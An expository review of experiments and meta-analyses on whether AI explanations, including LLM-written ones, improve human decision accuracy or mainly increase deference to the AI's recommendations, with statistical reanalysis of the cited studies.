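In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right on 70.8% of cases alone and 82.6% with an LLM. They were more likely to follow the LLM's advice when it had a supporting citation, even if the advice was wrong. They accepted right advice in 77% of the cases they had first got wrong when it had a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. They also gave up right answers for wrong advice 65% of the time with a supporting citation, compared with 8% without one. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have called it supportive because the advice had already convinced them.

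Kim and colleagues found that contradictions in an explanation could also protect people from accepting wrong answers. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent (p = 0.002). The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier. Agreement was also only about 3.5 points lower than for wrong answers with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

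### Showing the recommendation first

The first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* showed participants the AI's recommendation and the explanation separately. The 27 participants, all master's students, worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel from eight options. For each puzzle, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was a paragraph by the LLM Claude 3.7 Sonnet for some puzzles and a heatmap from a different model for others.

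Having people respond to the recommendation before they see the explanation separates the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. Any further change in their answers comes from the explanation or from another look at the puzzle. This design also compares people with themselves, so differences in ability between groups don't matter. As with any sequential design, though, people may stick with their earlier answers.

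| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points, and the explanation did not raise it further (p = 0.96). Confidence rose only after the explanation (p = 0.01).

The lack of a gain in accuracy is hard to explain with a simple deference account. If explanations persuade people to follow a more accurate AI, some people who had resisted its answer should have accepted it after reading the explanation, and accuracy should have risen. Perhaps the answer alone had already persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

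But the AI may not have been much more accurate than the participants on these puzzles. Participants read that it was right about 76% of the time, a figure that combines one model's 87.9% on a standard test set with Claude's 62.5% on 16 puzzles. The paper's appendix analyses 206 answers to puzzles on which the participant and the AI initially disagreed. The percentages there imply that the AI was right on 108 of these, or 52%, and that participants scored 50.0% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.5% after seeing the explanation. These scores are so close to the main results that the main results probably also cover only disagreements.

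If so, even copying the AI every time would have given only 52% accuracy. An explanation that raised switching by ten points would have added about 1.5 points to accuracy, far too little to detect with 27 people.

In a second experiment, the accuracy gap between the AI and its users was known and much wider. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on 60%, while people working alone scored 24.6%. The 100 participants were split into five groups, and the four with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. The published rates imply that the group with LLM explanations scored about 57%, so adding the explanation to the AI's answer raised accuracy by at most 3.5 points and may have lowered it.

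That gap is almost as wide as the one in the hotel-review experiment, where a heatmap added 10.6 points. A wide gap evidently does not guarantee a gain from explanations. But with 20 people in each group, this experiment could have missed a real gain of several points. The researchers also selected the puzzles separately for each kind of help.

### A gain that deference can't explain

The same paper's third experiment gave the opposite result. Its 80 participants answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which answered six correctly. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

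| What participants saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Answered correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the LLM's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Copying the AI on every question would have scored 60%, so at least 12.5 points of the last group's score came from something other than blind deference. These participants accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. No group worked entirely alone, so the experiment doesn't establish complementary performance, but the gain over the AI's own score is the largest in any of these studies.

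The researchers suggest that written explanations suit verbal questions better than visual puzzles. The prompt given to ChatGPT-5 may also have helped. It called for a sentence or two about each of the four options, so participants could probably compare them instead of reading a case for one answer.

The result needs replicating because each group had only 20 people and the AI got only four questions wrong. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The raw difference in accuracy is large enough that this may not matter much.

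### Making the explanation more persuasive

If fluent prose works by persuading people, more persuasive prose should make them defer to the model more. Marusich and colleagues tested this with three prompts for GPT-4o. The neutral prompt asked for an explanation of the prediction, the second asked for a "persuasive style", and the third for a "propaganda and logical fallacies style". With the third prompt, GPT-4o described a woman in the income data as "a beacon of success and prosperity in the land of opportunity".

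Accuracy did not change significantly, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and lower accuracy. The neutral explanations raised reliance most clearly. Reliance tapered off with the propaganda, which also took people longest to respond to. The explanations had no clear effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

Participants in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the difference was clearest among those who saw only the prediction. Participants who also saw an explanation agreed with wrong predictions more often. This looks like worse judgement, but the paper shows these results only in a graph and reports no statistical test of them.

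Each version had 80 participants across the two tasks. The share who beat the AI was 30.0% with the prediction alone, 31.2% with neutral explanations, 22.5% with persuasive ones and 23.8% with propaganda. These differences were not significant. Combining the persuasive and propaganda groups and comparing them with the other two still gives a p-value of about 0.13. Some people also beat the AI because it happened to do badly on their 20 cases.

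Showing an LLM's reasoning may have another drawback. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared showing people no reasoning with showing them brief or extensive reasoning. As the title indicates, people who saw reasoning trusted the AI more but made less use of knowledge that they had and the AI lacked.

### Beating the AI without judging its arguments

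A person working with a model can look better at evaluating its explanations than they are. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. The original paper suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one turn. Recchia and colleagues propose that many participants simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

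A small calculation shows how well this rule can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of questions and guesses among four options on the rest, for an accuracy of 55%. The AI is right 60% of the time, on the questions the person knows as well as on the others. By deferring only when they don't know, the person scores

40% + 60% × 60% = 76%,

which beats both partners without evaluating a single argument. The team's lead over the AI is the share of answers the person knows times the AI's error rate. It is 16 points here, but only two if the AI is right 95% of the time.

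Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions outside their expertise, to limit the role of prior knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of these questions correctly. The study found no evidence that people who talked with GPT-4 were more accurate than GPT-4 alone. Reading GPT-4's arguments for both answers beforehand helped people when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

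In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers without help were less accurate than the AI on every requirement, but reviewers with its help were generally more accurate than either the AI or the unaided reviewers. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but accepted some. The study tested the assistant as a whole, so the gain can't be credited to its explanations alone.

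## What pooled analyses of many experiments show

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a gain of a few points. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect more precisely. Researchers usually put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If individual scores typically vary by ten points, a gain of five points gives g = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers also look for moderators, which are features of the experiments that go with larger or smaller effects, such as whether the AI explained its answers. A moderator analysis mostly compares different experiments, so it can't show that the feature caused the difference.

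### Teams, people alone and the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only papers that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives Hedges' g with 95% intervals.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Team compared with people alone | Team compared with the better partner |
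|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| AI stronger than people | 249 | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| People stronger than AI | 121 | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| AI gave explanations | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| AI gave no explanations | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

On average, human-AI teams outperformed people working alone but did not outperform the better of the person and the AI, as in the audit of the early studies. Results varied widely, though, and 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes that measured accuracy on decision tasks favoured the team over the better of the two alone.

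Where the AI was stronger, teams outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.74 and fell short of the AI by 0.54, so they closed roughly 58% of the gap. People would have done as well by siding with the AI in 58% of disagreements, chosen at random. The comparison is rough because the two effect sizes may use different standard deviations.

Blind deference can't explain why teams also did better than people alone where people were stronger. (The two figures in that row measure the same thing and differ only because they come from separate regressions. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed these experiments by themselves, both were 0.39.)

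Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. If people and the AI made independent errors on the birds, always siding with whichever was right would have scored about 95%, so the teams gained nine of a possible 14 points over people working alone.

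Publication bias may have inflated the gains. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of it when they compared people using AI with people alone, but not when they compared them with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The two comparisons are the same, however, when people do better than the AI. Researchers may be less likely to publish an experiment in which a poor AI made people perform worse.

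### Explanations as a moderator

Explanations made no significant difference in either comparison, and neither did confidence scores. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to give these features less attention and study other factors, such as the kind of task and the strengths of each partner. (The p-values printed beside the two explanation figures in the last column don't match their intervals, so the intervals are the better guide.)

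This result is weaker evidence about deference than it looks, because explanations could have increased deference in every experiment without detectably changing the average. Suppose explanations made people switch to the AI's answer in ten more of every hundred disagreements, whether or not the AI was right. By the figures above, this would raise the team's score by about 0.13 where the AI was stronger and lower it by about 0.17 where people were stronger. Averaged over all 370 effect sizes, the net gain would be about 0.03, which is far too small to detect.

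A better test would measure whether the effect of explanations depends on whether the user or the model is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues expected some moderators to interact but had too few studies to detect such interactions.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and proposed that explanations help mainly when people also get feedback. Participants were told the right answers during the task in only ten of the papers. Where the AI gave explanations, teams with feedback performed 0.30 above the better of the person or the AI working alone (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48), while teams without feedback performed 0.31 below it (−0.48 to −0.11). Feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is and perhaps which explanations to distrust.

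However, none of the 74 papers compared groups with and without feedback, and only four of the ten with feedback tested explanations. One of the four was the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people and the AI had matched accuracy. Every group that saw the AI's recommendations, even the one without explanations, did better than either people or the AI alone. The positive result may therefore be due more to the matched accuracy than to explanations or feedback. When Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original moderators added, the direction of the effect held. But a moderator that records only whether people or the AI performed better can't account for the size of the gap between them.

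### Explanations compared with recommendations alone

A more direct approach is to pool only experiments that randomly assigned people to see a recommendation with or without an explanation. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) did this for classification tasks in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Of the 393 articles they found, nine had the necessary data.

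| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Participants | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation, compared with no help | 33 | 5,083 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Recommendation and explanation, compared with recommendation alone | 11 | 999 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |

The second row suggests that most of the benefit in the first row came from the recommendation, although the two rows draw on partly different experiments. The interval still includes an average gain of up to 0.30, which would be three points if individual scores had a standard deviation of ten points. The effect differed between experiments, and Schemmer and colleagues estimate that in a new setting it could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

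They counted confidence scores as explanations, and judging by their list of treatments, two of the 11 comparisons tested only a confidence score. Under this definition, the confidence-only groups of Bansal and colleagues also had explanations, so that experiment contributed nothing to the second row. The nine articles also do not include the 2019 hotel-review experiment, in which a heatmap produced a gain of 10.6 points.

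An average close to zero is compatible with deference, because the AI's lead in accuracy was often small. The articles include the toxicity experiment by Carton and colleagues, where people were more accurate than the model, and the reoffending experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, where the model led by about five points. But explanations that had no effect would give the same average. Schemmer and colleagues did not test whether explanations helped more where the AI had a larger lead, and 11 comparisons would probably have been too few to tell.

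A newer meta-analysis of three times as many articles reaches a similar conclusion. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared AI support with and without explanations among 7,706 participants and found that explanations added only small gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger improvements, so even the small average gain may be an overestimate.

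### Accepting right and wrong advice

Overall accuracy combines the effects of right and wrong advice. Berger and colleagues separated these effects when they compared AI advice with a scheme in which a second person settles disagreements. They used ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos.

When people and the AI disagreed, people took its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they usually kept their own answers. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so this reluctance made them less accurate.

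Berger and colleagues describe these choices with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes. In the notation used earlier, s1 is the switch rate when the AI is right and s2 the rate when it is wrong. The two measures are

d′ = z(s1) − z(s2),

c = −½·[z(s1) + z(s2)],

where z converts a rate into the matching point on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination between right and wrong advice. A positive c means that people tend to reject advice, and a negative c that they tend to accept it. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63.

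Explanations that only increased deference would lower c and leave d′ unchanged, while any that helped people spot the AI's mistakes would raise d′. Berger and colleagues examined 16 further conditions from four of the datasets and found no clear overall pattern in either measure.

This counts against the idea that explanations always increase deference, but the test was rough. Four of the 16 conditions did not combine a recommendation with an explanation. Three showed hotel-review readers an explanation but no label, and the fourth was the statement of the AI's accuracy. For the hotel, beer and book reviews, Berger and colleagues also had to estimate switch rates by comparing separate groups. They set the rate to zero whenever the group with advice had moved away from the AI's answer on an item, which could distort both measures.

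The effect of the advice on accuracy doesn't depend on these estimates. In the pooled model, AI advice made people about 5.5 points more accurate when it was right and 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, the net gain is about three points. If the AI had been right only half the time, the two effects would have nearly cancelled out.

One of the four datasets tested explanations on specialists. In an experiment by Chanda and colleagues, 116 clinicians diagnosed the same skin lesions three times, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and an explanation. Each explanation named the lesion features the AI had detected and marked their locations. Berger and colleagues report that adding explanations did not improve on showing the AI's diagnosis alone. The clinicians had already answered twice before seeing the explanations,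 so some may have repeated their earlier answers.

### Experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, preprint, October 2026) covers generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. AI agents found the papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the results. Unlike the 2024 meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* did not require papers to report how the AI performed alone.

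The averages were similar to the earlier ones. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 effect sizes with a score for the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

Augmentation was larger where the AI outperformed people (p = 0.007), especially in decision tasks. It was also larger where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002), but neither the text nor the supplement reports that explanations were associated with performance relative to whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Division of labour, in which people and the AI handle different parts of a task, is the only feature of the working process that the text links to both outcomes.

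This pattern fits the deference account, which holds that people who follow a more accurate AI improve their scores but don't outperform the AI, and that they improve more when the AI's lead over them is larger.

But part of the association with the AI's strength may be a statistical artefact. If the unaided group does badly by chance, the AI looks stronger by comparison and the team's improvement over people alone looks larger. The two would therefore be somewhat correlated even if the AI's real strength made no difference.

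Within a single experiment, an explanation that raises the team's score by three points raises it by the same amount relative to both people alone and the better partner, whether the explanation works through deference or better judgement. So if explanations really are associated with one outcome and not the other, the reason must lie in differences between the experiments.

One possibility is that AIs that give explanations also tend to have a larger lead over their users. Researchers may ask for explanations mostly in decision tasks, where the AI's lead was widest. Augmentation would then be larger in experiments with explanations even if nobody read them. The early studies had the same confound, but here it would operate between experiments. Another possibility is that explanations are related to both outcomes, but 171 effect sizes are too few to show it.

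Vaccaro and colleagues call their moderator analyses exploratory and say that they cannot establish causes. They tested each moderator separately, although the moderators overlap, and did not correct for the number of tests. A p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after a standard correction for up to 25 tests, so the overlap is a bigger concern than chance.

The extraction may also contain errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. An agent built on another company's model checked 30 more at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even with no errors in 30 papers, the true share of papers with an error could be as high as 10%. The preprint gives no separate error rate for the coding of moderators, the step that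 matters most here. It can be hard to tell whether a language model "gave an explanation", because its answers often include reasons anyway.

### How often researchers report the AI's own score

Of the 451 experiments with generative AI, only 54 (12%) measured the AI alone. The other 88% show that people improved with the AI's help, but not whether they would have done even better by copying it. Readers also can't calculate how much of the improvement deference would explain, although they can for the hotel reviews, using the published figures. The 54 experiments may not be typical, because researchers who measure the AI alone may choose different tasks.

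Vaccaro and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the few studies measuring performance with generative AI tended to leave out how well the AI did alone. For decision tasks, researchers can usually add this easily, because they already have the AI's recommendations and the right answers and only need to report how often the two match. Writing and programming tasks take more work, because someone has to grade what the AI produces by itself.

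Many experiments also lack a prediction-only condition. Three of the nine articles in the 2022 meta-analysis had no group that saw only the recommendation, and *AutoAnalysis* did not require one.
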